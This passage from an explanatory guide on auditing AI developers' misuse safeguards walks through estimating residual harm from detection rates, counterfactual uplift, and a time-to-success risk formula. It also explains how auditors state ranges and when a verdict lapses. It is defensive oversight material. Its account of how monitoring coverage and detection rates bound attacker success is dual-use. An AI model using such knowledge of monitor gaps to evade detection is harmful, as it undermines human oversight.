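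Developers can't observe the number of attempts directly. They might estimate it by dividing confirmed cases by the detection rate, but an error in that rate affects the estimate of residual harm twice. With 100 confirmed cases and a 50% detection rate, there were about 200 attempts and $56 million of residual harm. If the true detection rate was 12%, the same 100 cases would mean about 830 attempts and $310 million of residual harm, assuming the same average damage.

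Attackers who keep trying are more likely to complete at least one attempt undetected, so the auditor should ask whether the developer counts attempts or attackers, and how often banned users return.

#### What attackers would do otherwise

Some of the residual harm would have happened without this developer's model, because attackers could have used an open-weight model, another company's service or their own skills. If the same people would have caused $35 million of damage anyway, the model accounts for about $21 million of the $56 million in the original example. Banned attackers may also go on to cause damage with other tools. If that adds another $5 million, the total rises to $61 million and the model's contribution to $26 million.

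An auditor has to find out which of these quantities the developer promised to limit. Clymer and colleagues set a limit on the added risk. A developer could meet such a limit because its model is well protected, or because attackers already have an equally good alternative. The second reason no longer holds if the developer releases a model much stronger than anyone else's.

Their method calculates the risk from the time that attackers are willing to spend:

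risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and subtracts what the risk would be if the model didn't exist.

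Safeguards reduce the average chance of success by making attacks take longer. Suppose an attacker needs ten days with an unprotected model to reach a 30% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days. Half the attackers give up after 15 days and half continue for 60. Only the patient half now reach the 30% chance, so the average falls from 30% to 15%. If the patient half would have a 10% chance without any AI model and the others would have none, the average without a model is 5%. The safeguarded model therefore adds ten percentage points, compared with 25 for an unprotected one.

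This calculation includes attackers who give up, which the detection formula leaves out. However, it assumes that the number of attempts a year is fixed and that the model affects risk only through the time needed. It also doesn't count the benefit of stopping an intrusion halfway. An auditor can run both calculations and look for the reason if the results are very different.

#### Stating the result

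Most of these inputs are estimates, so the auditor should publish a range and state the assumption behind each end. For the invented developer, detection might range from 12% if the serious attackers are careful to 60% if vetting keeps them out of the unmonitored traffic. The developer passes only if the residual harm is acceptable across the whole range, or if it can show why the low end is unrealistic.

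The auditor should also state when the verdict will lapse. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. This verdict might lapse if cross-request coverage falls below 80%, recall on the weekly examples falls below 70%, or the developer releases a more capable model.
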